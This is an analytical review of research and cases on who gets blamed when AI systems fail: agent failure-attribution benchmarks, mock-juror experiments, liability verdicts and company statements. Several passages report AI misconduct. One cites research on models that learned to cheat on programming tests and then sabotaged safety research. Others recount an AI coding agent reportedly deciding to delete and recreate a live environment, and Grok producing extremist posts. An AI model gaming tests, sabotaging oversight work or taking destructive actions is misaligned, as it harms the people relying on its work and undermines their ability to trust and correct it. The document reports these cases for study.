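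Douer and Meyer warn that managers may therefore blame users who were right to trust a good system. The experiment supports this only weakly, because observers did not give higher ratings overall. If the scale is read as running from 0% to 100%, their rating of 3.1 for the accurate system corresponds to 35%, below the measured share.

### The dairy control room

The evidence about actual managers comes from *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019), a study of a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor signals that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, one of the factory's 30 sensors short-circuits and signals that a container is empty when it still holds milk.

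The operator can walk over and check whether the container is empty, but this takes 15 minutes and costs about 750 shekels in lost production. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels. False alerts are so rare that even when the operator suspects one, the container is empty 99.8% of the time. In that case, checking costs about 748 shekels on average, compared with 11 for flushing. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, and an operator who does so has a responsibility of 0.

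Douer and colleagues then described an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. They asked five employees how responsible the operator was. The control-room operator gave a low figure, while the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker held the operator fully or almost fully responsible. In another story, the operator doubted a correct alert and went to check it. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the delay, so operators in this factory could apparently expect blame whether they trusted the system or doubted it.

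Five people in one factory are only anecdotal evidence, as Douer and colleagues acknowledge. The figure of 0 depends on which actions the calculation includes. The supervisor in the story had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full one lasts about four hours. The real supervisor objected that the operator could have called to ask. The calculation leaves out that option, though a phone call takes far less time than a 15-minute walk. Even if the managers were too harsh on the operator, they may have noticed a missing check. The factory could supply that check by showing on the control-room screen when each container was last filled, which would help no matter who was to blame.

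### Scores that add up to more than 100%

Schoenherr and Thomson (2024), in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, looked for mistakes in the ratings themselves. In two experiments, university students read about failures of automation and rated the responsibility of the operator, the developer and the AI. The three ratings added up to more than 100%. Schoenherr and Thomson take this as a sign that the students were not wholly rational, and suggest that trust in the AI may stand in for trust in its developers.

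A total above 100% would be a mistake only if people had to divide a fixed amount of responsibility among the parties. Carro and Lagnado's participants instead rated each party on a separate scale. In the triage case, the low score, the high threshold and the missing override were each necessary for the injury, so someone could reasonably call each one fully responsible. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* also reports a survey that used separate scales for the driver, the car and the manufacturer, each running from "totally not" to "totally" responsible.

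### Finding the technical cause

Engineers can investigate an AI system more directly than they can investigate a person. They can replay a failure with one thing changed, as CARE does, but this is harder with agents because they behave partly at random. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same system can go about the same task in very different ways. One successful rerun therefore proves little. If the original agent fails on six of ten reruns and the agent with a new tool fails on five, the old tool probably wasn't the main problem.

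If engineers suspect certain training records, they can train one model with those records and an otherwise identical model without them. This is close to a but-for test, but it is expensive for a large model. Testing copies of the model saved during training is cheaper and can show when a behaviour appeared, though not which example or reward produced it.

The easiest method is to read the log of what the agent did. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, each labeled with the agent responsible and the "decisive error". An error is decisive if it passes a but-for test, meaning that correcting that one action, with everything before it unchanged, would have made the task succeed. If several errors qualify, the benchmark's rule for cause selection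 is to choose the earliest.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these failures. The agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the right information. At step 16, another agent left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in one ranking, and used the eleventh-place film instead. The error first reached the user at step 19, when the system answered five instead of six, but the decisive error was at step 16.

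In 2025, the best automated results on Who&When were 53.5% for naming the right agent and only 14.2% for finding the right step. Newer methods do much better. Deng and colleagues' DeFA maps which steps used information from earlier ones, traces how suspicious steps affected later ones, and has a language model choose the decisive error. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's internal activity as it processed the logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from asking five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models directly.

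| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When, shorter logs | – | 45.4% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When, longer logs | – | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, five models | Who&When, shorter logs | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, five models | Who&When, longer logs | 57–82% | 25–39% |
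| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 logs | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When Pro | – | 91.4% |

DeFA's 52.7% is the best of these results on the whole original benchmark. The much higher scores on Who&When Pro come from failures that researchers caused by inserting errors into agents' work, so the true cause is known, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Guessing is also easier on Pro, where a step picked at random is right 26% of the time, compared with 16% on the shorter Who&When logs and 6% on the longer ones. Jin and colleagues' classifier had the further advantage of being trained on other failures from Pro. For natural failures, a success rate of about half is the safer estimate.

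Even that estimate depends on how reliable the recorded answers are. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the original failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They settled the uncertain labels by discussion. The definition of a decisive error, however, requires correcting the step and seeing whether the task succeeds. Some of the automated methods' apparent mistakes may therefore be the experts' mistakes. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also describes labels of this kind as costly and often ambiguous.

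A model's stated diagnosis may leave out useful information that a simple classifier can recover from its internal activity. On the shorter logs, one small open model named the right step at most 14% of the time, while Zheng and colleagues' classifier found it 48% of the time. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The name may be an overstatement, since only the classifier had learned from labelled failures.

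A partly reliable diagnosis can still lead to better fixes. DeFA located the decisive error to within three steps in 72% of the Who&When failures, which gives an engineer a place to start. Deng and colleagues passed its diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a program that rewrites an agent's instructions after failures. The share of later tasks the agents got right was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when Trace2Skill worked without the diagnoses. This is direct evidence that better information about a cause can produce a better fix, at least when a program applies the fix automatically.

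### Data or model?

A log can show that an agent misread a table, but not whether the cause was bad training data or some other flaw in the model. Researchers argued publicly about the same question in June 2020, after PULSE, a Duke University program that generates sharp faces from blurred ones, turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed training data that consisted mostly of white faces. He predicted that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on faces from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to biased data. LeCun replied that he had never said data was the only cause.

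If so, LeCun emphasized one cause without ruling out the others, which is not a misattribution. But an engineer who heard only his first remark could easily have concluded that new photographs would solve the problem.

In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that design choices can make a model more or less harmful even when the data stay the same. For example, developers often compress a model by deleting many of its internal connections so that it runs on cheaper devices. This may barely change overall accuracy but sharply increase errors for groups that are rare in the data. Hooker also pointed out that repairing the data is often impractical because developers may not know which records belong to which group.

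In a case like this, the skewed data and the compression can both be but-for causes. If the triage company had compressed its model, it might have protected the woman either by collecting more women's records or by compressing the model less. Asking whether the data or the model was at fault would hide one of those options.

Laboratory experiments can separate possible causes because researchers control the training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The behaviour therefore depended on the context of the request as well as the flawed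 code.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar problem to rewards used in training. Their models were rewarded for passing programming tests, learned to cheat on them, and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the cheating that had set it off continued.

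Both experiments started from a known change in training. Working backwards from a finished model is harder, because the developer may have no second model that differs from it in only one respect.

### What incident records leave out

Public databases provide only limited evidence of what usually causes AI failures. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies heavily on news reports and lists the "alleged" developer and deployer of each system. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) proposed a way to classify the technical causes of the database's incidents. They separate known causes from potential ones because public reports rarely contain enough technical detail.

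The database is a poor check on public opinion. If newspapers wrongly blame a model and the database repeats their account, the two will agree even though both are wrong. Companies' reports to regulators could contain better evidence, but only if someone investigated the cause first.

The people who want to know the cause often can't investigate it. An outsider with a complete log could use DeFA or Jin and colleagues' classifier, because both use a separate language model to examine the log. Replaying a failure also requires the same version of the model, its instructions and its tools. Comparing training stages requires the copies of the model saved at each stage, and retraining requires the data. Usually only the developer has all of these, and it may also have the most to lose from the answer. In the triage case, the hospital could check whether a lower threshold would have set off the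 alert, but only the company could find out whether training on more women's records would have raised the patient's score.

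## Where does blame go when the AI system cannot be held liable?

Jurors in a lawsuit over the triage case might decide that the AI tool was mostly to blame, but they could not make it pay, because the law does not recognise an AI system as a person who can be sued. They would have to divide the fault among the software company, the hospital, the nurse and perhaps the patient. If they moved the tool's share to the patient, she would receive less money and the company would have less reason to improve its product.

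Blame leakage occurs when people first blame an AI system, learn that it cannot be at fault, and then move the blame to the user or the victim instead of the company offering the system. Real verdicts cannot show how often this happens, because verdict forms never list an AI system as a party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues therefore tested for it in mock jurors.

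### Four invented lawsuits

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four short stories about a $100,000 loss. In every story, the victim sues the user and the "deployer", which here means the company that developed the AI system and offers it to customers.

The participants first learned a definition of legal fault, under which a party was at fault if it had acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise (the but-for test), and an observer could have foreseen that kind of harm. In phase 1, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. In phase 2, they learned that the AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. In phase 3, they learned how courts turn percentages of fault into payments, then divided the fault once more while a calculator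 showed what each defendant might have to pay.

Of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks for both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI at least once. Across the two stories, 97 of 389 usable answers (25%) did so.

| Story | What happened | Answers blaming the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for other users | 39.6% |
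| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks an AI to speed up his website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from their shared server | 37.1% |
| Fake kidnapping | A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and a scammer uses one of the recordings to trick her husband into paying a ransom | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet and a friend's advice to fast, and the fasting damages his kidneys | 9.5% |

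People blamed the AI most often in the two stories where it had clearly contributed to the loss. In the weight-loss story, participants had read that the man's doctor considered the diet safe and that the harm came from fasting, which was the friend's idea. Those who still blamed the AI seem to have misidentified the cause.

The written explanations show that participants meant different things by blaming the AI. In the data-loss story, one juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting files without asking, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35% but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to, which traced the AI's behaviour back to somebody who could change it.

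Seeing AI as humanlike explained little of this. At the end of the study, participants rated how far the AI systems they use can plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. The fault they gave the AI in the stories correlated only weakly with their ratings of those systems' abilities (ρ = 0.12) and feelings (ρ = 0.11), and both correlations could be zero. However, two thirds of participants gave the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure, and no participants rated the AI in the stories, so a more humanlike AI might still have attracted more blame.

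### Two measures of leakage

One juror's answers to the manuscript story show how the measurement works. In phase 1, the juror gave 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In phase 2, they gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. Calculating how much blame leaked requires deciding where the AI's 15% should have gone.

Call the AI's original share *a*. Once the AI is off the list, the other three shares must add up to 100 again, so together they have to grow by *a*. The absolute measure assumes that the company should take all of this growth. Any net gain by the victim and the user is then leakage:

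L_abs = ΔV + ΔU = a − ΔD

ΔV, ΔU and ΔD are the changes in the shares of the victim, the user and the company (the deployer). The juror added 15 points to the victim's share and 10 to the user's, so the absolute leakage is 25 points.

The proportional measure assumes instead that the three remaining shares should keep their original ratio. A party that started with a share *s* should end with 100*s*/(100 − *a*). Leakage is whatever the victim and the user receive beyond that:

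L_prop = [V₂ − 100V₁/(100 − a)] + [U₂ − 100U₁/(100 − a)]

The subscripts stand for the phases. The victim's 10% should have grown to 10/0.85 = 11.8%, and the user's 35% to 41.2%. The proportional leakage is therefore (25 − 11.8) + (45 − 41.2), or about 17 points.

Both results exceed the 15 points removed from the AI because the juror also took 10 points away from the company. Two other jurors began with the same four shares. One gave all 15 points to the company, which is no leakage by either measure. The other ended with 12%, 47% and 41%, which is 8 points of absolute leakage and, apart from rounding, no proportional leakage.

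Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as leakage if the victim or the user gained more than one percentage point, or more than a tenth of the AI's original share where that was larger. By the absolute measure, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI showed leakage (73%). It went to the user in 31 of them, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, only 26 of 95 answers did (27%), with 13 going to the user, 10 to the victim and 3 to both. (Two jurors had given the AI all of the fault, which leaves nothing to rescale.)

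These figures, including the 73%, are the percentage of answers that showed any leakage, not the percentage of the AI's blame that leaked. Because most participants never blamed the AI, leakage appeared in about 18% of all usable answers by the absolute measure and 7% by the proportional one.

### Which measure is right?

The law has precedents for two ways of reassigning an AI system's share of the blame. If the system is like an employee, the company should take all of that share. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a 2021 Pennsylvania case, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court added the two together. If the system is more like a bankrupt wrongdoer, the other parties should divide its share in proportion to their own fault, as American courts and statutes usually require. In a 1983 California case, two defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault became responsible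 for 20% and 80% because a third could not pay.

The proportional measure can miss the most lopsided results. The juror who gave the AI 65% of the blame for deleting the files gave the company none. Rescaling would leave the company at zero and shift all 65 points to the victim and the user, yet the formula would show no leakage.

The absolute measure errs in the opposite direction, because it counts any blame that moves to the user as leakage even when the user deserves it. The restaurant owner gave the AI a password without mentioning that the server also held his neighbour's files, so a juror could reasonably hold him partly responsible for what the AI then did. The 73% is how often the company failed to absorb the AI's blame, and the 27% is how often the victim or the user did worse than if the juror had simply removed the AI from the list of parties, so neither figure is a rate of misattribution.

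American states differ in how they turn fault into payments. Under the study's two baseline rules, courts deduct the victim's share of the fault, and each defendant pays only for its own share. For a $100,000 loss, the choices in the manuscript story lead to the following payments.

| Phase 2 answer | Victim | Company | User | Victim can recover | If the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
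| Company takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| All shares grow in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | $88,200 | $47,100 |
| What the juror decided | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

When liability shifts from the company to the user, the victim is worse off only if the user cannot pay. The company pays less either way, so it has less reason to stop its system from memorising what people upload.

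### When jurors can see the money

In phase 3, a third of the participants learned the payment rules used in the table. For the rest, Nguyen and colleagues replaced one of those rules with one under which crossing a fault threshold sharply changes the payment. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. Under joint and several liability, a defendant who is 1% at fault may have to pay everything the victim is owed. Two milder rules set the threshold at 50% for the victim and 51% for the company. Jurors who felt sorry for the victim might therefore adjust their fault percentages to reach the result they wanted.

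Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a cliff, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned the gradual rules. None of the four rules had a significant effect by itself, but together they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the cliff by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

Only a few jurors changed a fault percentage enough to change who would pay. One raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for everything. This juror assumed the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, though nothing in the story suggests this. Another cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which let him keep his compensation, and called it "a small adjustment". Neither mentioned money. Anyone who used these findings to decide what needed fixing would be relying on facts the jurors had assumed, or percentages they had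 chosen, after seeing who would pay.

Nguyen and colleagues propose making companies and users who are careless with generative AI jointly and severally liable, as companies can be under the EU's new product liability rules. In the manuscript story, the victim could then collect $75,000 from the company even if the user had no money. The victim would still lose the other $15,000 because of taking on more of the fault, and the rule would not help at all if the jurors found the company blameless.

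Nguyen and colleagues also infer that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to get money from a company. The experiment was a weak test of this. Participants heard nothing about who could afford to pay, and many of their answers were far from any threshold where a small change in fault would sharply change the victim's compensation. Among the answers used to study contributory negligence, only 23% gave the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault, the range in which they thought a sympathetic juror might reduce it to zero.

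### How firm are the leakage figures?

No group simply answered the same question twice. Every participant lost the AI as an option between phases 1 and 2, so we can't tell how much of the change came from removing it and how much came from participants reconsidering their answers. The juror who took 10 points away from the company, for example, may just have changed their mind. The comparison group in phase 3 can't separate these two effects either, because it had also learned payment rules.

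Some drift is likely because the percentages were rough. Participants ranked the parties sensibly. When they thought one party had a stronger duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But when they described two parties in identical terms, they put the two shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. Nguyen and colleagues limited the drift by showing people their earlier answers. Having a group divide the fault among all four parties twice would show how much drift remained.

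Real jurors also never go through phase 1. They start with a form that leaves out the AI, and may never separately judge how much blame it deserves. A better test would give one group the four-party form and another the three-party form, then compare the averages.

The participants also differed from typical jurors. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed at least 100 earlier online studies, and another 94 people dropped out before finishing. Nobody discussed a verdict with anyone else. Deliberation could reduce leakage if one juror pointed out that the company had built the system, or increase it if a persuasive juror disliked the victim.

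### The nearest human

Blame leakage resembles an older idea, the moral crumple zone. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person operating an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by placing the blame on the nearest human operator.

One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because somebody had left valves shut after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

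Headlines blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that most of the coverage left out the design of the control room and the managers who had ignored clogged filters. This is the subtler kind of misattribution, in which coverage treats one real cause as the whole explanation. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also stressed human failures, but it still proposed a better fix. One of its central recommendations was to design controls around the people who use them.

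More recent writers apply the idea to AI. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the woman. It warns that keeping a "human in the loop" can shift liability to users and contractors. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives an example close to the triage case, in which an operator is blamed for approving a patient category they could not check. It suggests that logs should record both what the operator could see at the time and what they decided. In the hospital, such a log would show whether the nurse saw only the number 55 or also the symptoms behind it.

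The mock-juror study gives only limited support to Elish's idea of a crumple zone. By the proportional measure, the user gained blame in 16 of 95 answers and the victim in 13, so jurors hardly singled out the user. The users in those stories were also customers with their own plans, not workers told to watch a machine. Nyilasy and colleagues found that employees with an AI partner were given extra responsibility, which is closer to what Elish describes. Her own cases show how a crumple zone can form, but she chose them for that purpose, so they can't show how common it is.

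### A real verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* involved a human who did have control. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate, but Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive. McGee told the police, "I dropped my phone, and looked down" (WYSU, 2025). The car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

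In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on the driver, McGee, and 33% on Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla must pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and argues that Tesla probably cannot keep relying on blaming the driver.

McGee, the nearest human, got most of the blame, but that doesn't make him a moral crumple zone, because he could have watched the road and doing so would probably have prevented the crash. The verdict also can't show any leakage of blame, because the jurors had no chance to blame Autopilot separately from Tesla. They might have assigned the software 30% of the blame and counted it all against Tesla, or shifted half of it to McGee.

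The jury's fault percentages are also a poor guide to Tesla's incentives. About four fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages, which an appeal court could remove without changing the jury's view of who was at fault. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, asks for this in a brief supporting Tesla. It argues that the plaintiffs tried the case only under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, and that punishment makes no sense when someone else bears 67% of the fault. But a jury could find a company's conduct outrageous even if it thought the driver behaved worse.

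In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry from July 2026.

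### Colorado's rule

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets out in advance who can share the fault in one kind of AI case. It covers decisions made from January 1, 2027, about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. It replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, which had faced a federal lawsuit and criticism in an executive order (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). In this law, "deployer" means the business that uses the tool.

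Suppose a Colorado bank uses a scoring tool that another company developed and turns down qualified women for loans. If the women sue under the state's discrimination laws, the court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the bank and how much to the developer. The developer is liable only if the bank used the tool as the developer intended, advertised or agreed. The bank cannot use the tool as an excuse, and neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

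The law does not expand joint and several liability, so if the developer went bankrupt, the women might never receive the developer's share of the damages. It does require both companies to keep certain records for three years, including version numbers and logs of changes, which could help establish what went wrong. It does not specify what jurors should do with the blame they would have assigned to the tool. But it creates no new way to put fault on the women, and the loan officer is not among the parties who share fault, so most of that blame would have to go to the bank or the developer.

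## How do company statements and news wording change who is blamed?

Unlike jurors, who hear from both sides, most people learn about an AI failure from a headline or a company statement, often before anyone has finished investigating. Details of wording, such as whether the AI has a name, could affect whom they blame.

### An AI with a dog

In December 2020, Stanford Medical Center had more than 1,300 resident physicians, many of them treating Covid patients. Only seven received vaccine doses in the first round, while some administrators and remote workers were included. Stanford's leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms", and protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) treats the episode as a warning that organisations can use AI as a scapegoat. Joo hypothesised that people blame an AI more, and the humans behind it less, when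 they think the AI has a mind.

In the first of three studies, people read about failures based on real ones, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. They rated how far the AI could plan, feel emotions and so on, then divided responsibility for the failure. The other two studies varied how the AI was described. In the second, some participants read only that a university had used an AI to decide who got vaccinated first. Others read that the AI was called Tay and was a tall, 30-year-old man who liked hiking and *Star Wars* and had a dog. In the third, an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old was either nameless or described as a guitar-playing "fun-loving guy" called Tony.

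| Study | Participants | How they assigned blame | Effect on the AI | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correlation) | 180 | Divided 100% | 3.8 points more per point of perceived mind | 3.0 points less |
| 2 (Tay) | 163 | Separate scales, 1 to 7 | 0.66 points more | No significant change |
| 3 (Tony) | 101 | Divided 100% | 0.35 standard deviations more | 0.34 standard deviations less |

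In both experiments, participants blamed the AI somewhat more when it had a humanlike profile. The evidence that these profiles protected the company is weaker, because the company received less blame only on the fixed-sum scales, where giving more blame to one party means giving less to the others. On separate scales, blame didn't fall significantly for anyone, and it trended slightly upwards for the humans.

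The third study's results also depend on one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction (p = .04 for the AI and .045 for the company). Two-tailed tests would give about .09 for both. Tony's profile said he could "make intentional decisions", so participants may have been responding to his freedom to act more than to his guitar. They still blamed the company more than the AI.

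Reporters choose whether to make an AI the subject of a sentence, and that choice can affect whom some readers blame. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, told people about a "Dr. AI" that gave dangerous health advice. One version described the AI as acting, and the other described it as an instrument that people used. People with little experience of AI held it more responsible when it was described as acting, but the wording made no such difference to more experienced people.

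Research on road crashes suggests that ordinary news wording can also affect blame. For *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, Goddard and colleagues (2019) gave 999 people different versions of a report about a driver hitting a pedestrian. Readers blamed the driver more and the pedestrian less when the sentences focused on the driver.

### Blaming the algorithm

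A company can also choose whether to blame a person or a machine. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments about companies whose mistakes had harmed customers. People reacted less negatively to the brand when an algorithm had made the mistake than when an employee had. They saw the algorithm as having less of a mind, and so as less responsible for the harm.

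This advantage shrank when the algorithm seemed human. That seems to conflict with Joo's idea that a humanlike AI shields its maker from blame, but the two studies measured different things. Someone can assign Tony a larger share of the blame and still think worse of the company that built it. A company that wants to keep its customers may therefore do better to blame software that doesn't seem human.

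Blaming an algorithm may be worse for other companies than for the company that does it. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung report 13 experiments with 3,724 people on government uses of AI, such as allocating benefits. After learning that one algorithm had failed, people expected another algorithm to fail too. They generalised less from one human official to another. They seemed to think of algorithms as more alike than people are.

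Distrusting one AI system because another failed is sometimes reasonable. If two hospitals buy the same triage tool and it misses a heart attack at one, the other has good reason to check its own. The distrust is a mistake when the systems share only the label "AI". It could also give the maker of the failed system less incentive to fix it, because competitors share the distrust.

### Amazon and its coding tools

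Amazon had a reason to blame a person rather than its AI coding tools. It sells those tools to other businesses, so, as GeekWire pointed out, stories about them causing outages were particularly unwelcome.

The dispute began in February 2026 with a Financial Times report, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026). Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent, change a system that shows customers their cloud costs, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers had also skipped the usual approval by a second person. One senior employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

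In a public rebuttal, Amazon attributed the December outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". An engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

The two accounts disagree about the facts less than they seem to. Both include an engineer with too much access, and Amazon's rebuttal does not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. If Kiro did, the damage probably required at least the broad permissions, the decision to delete and the missing second approval. Amazon would then be right that the permissions were a cause, but wrong to rule out Kiro's decision as another. A person with the same access could have done the same damage, but might never have thought of deleting the system to repair it.

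Some of the coverage was no more careful. The headline about a bot taking down AWS exaggerated the outage, which affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* made the opposite mistake by presenting Amazon's denial as a confirmation. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although Rosner-Uddin's sources said the engineers had allowed them. It also counts at least two AWS outages, but Amazon says the second incident happened outside AWS.

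Amazon's explanation served its interests but could be true, since an engineer may well have had the wrong permissions. But calling the failure "user error" leaves out the people responsible for Amazon's own choices. The company had built a system in which an AI agent inherited those permissions and could act without a second check, and according to Rosner-Uddin, it wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week.

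Amazon's announced fixes included staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Narrower permissions would more directly address the cause Amazon gave. Peer review addresses the employees' complaint about the missing approval, and it should help whichever account is right, because a second engineer can stop a destructive change whether a colleague or an AI agent proposes it. In this case, an incomplete public explanation does not seem to have prevented a sensible fix.

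A similar argument followed in March, after four serious failures on Amazon's shopping site in one week. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal meeting's briefing note, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times, which saw two versions of the note and reported that the reference was deleted before the meeting.

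Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. The incident would not have happened without the tool's advice, unless the engineer would have read the same outdated page and made the same mistake anyway. The deleted reference is weaker evidence against Amazon than it looks, because the deletion may have corrected an error in the draft.

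Amazon says it updated its internal guidance, which suits a failure that began with an outdated wiki. NDTV, citing Business Insider, also described a 90-day "code safety reset" with two reviews before each change to 335 critical systems. Amazon denies adding approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The report and the denial could both be true if the reviews apply to all code, whether or not it was written with AI.

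### Two explanations for Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain extremist posts by its chatbot Grok twice in 2025. In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about baseball or taxes. xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each question. The change had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI did not disclose who made it, as Neowin noted.

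The fixes matched the explanation that an unauthorized modification was to blame. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI would publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without a review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

However, something similar had already happened in February. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI. Both explanations may be true, but the incidents also happened because one person could rewrite the prompt unchecked, which xAI could have fixed in February.

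On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a software update the night before that had reactivated old instructions. Its engineers identified three of these instructions by running ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces them. The instructions were to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

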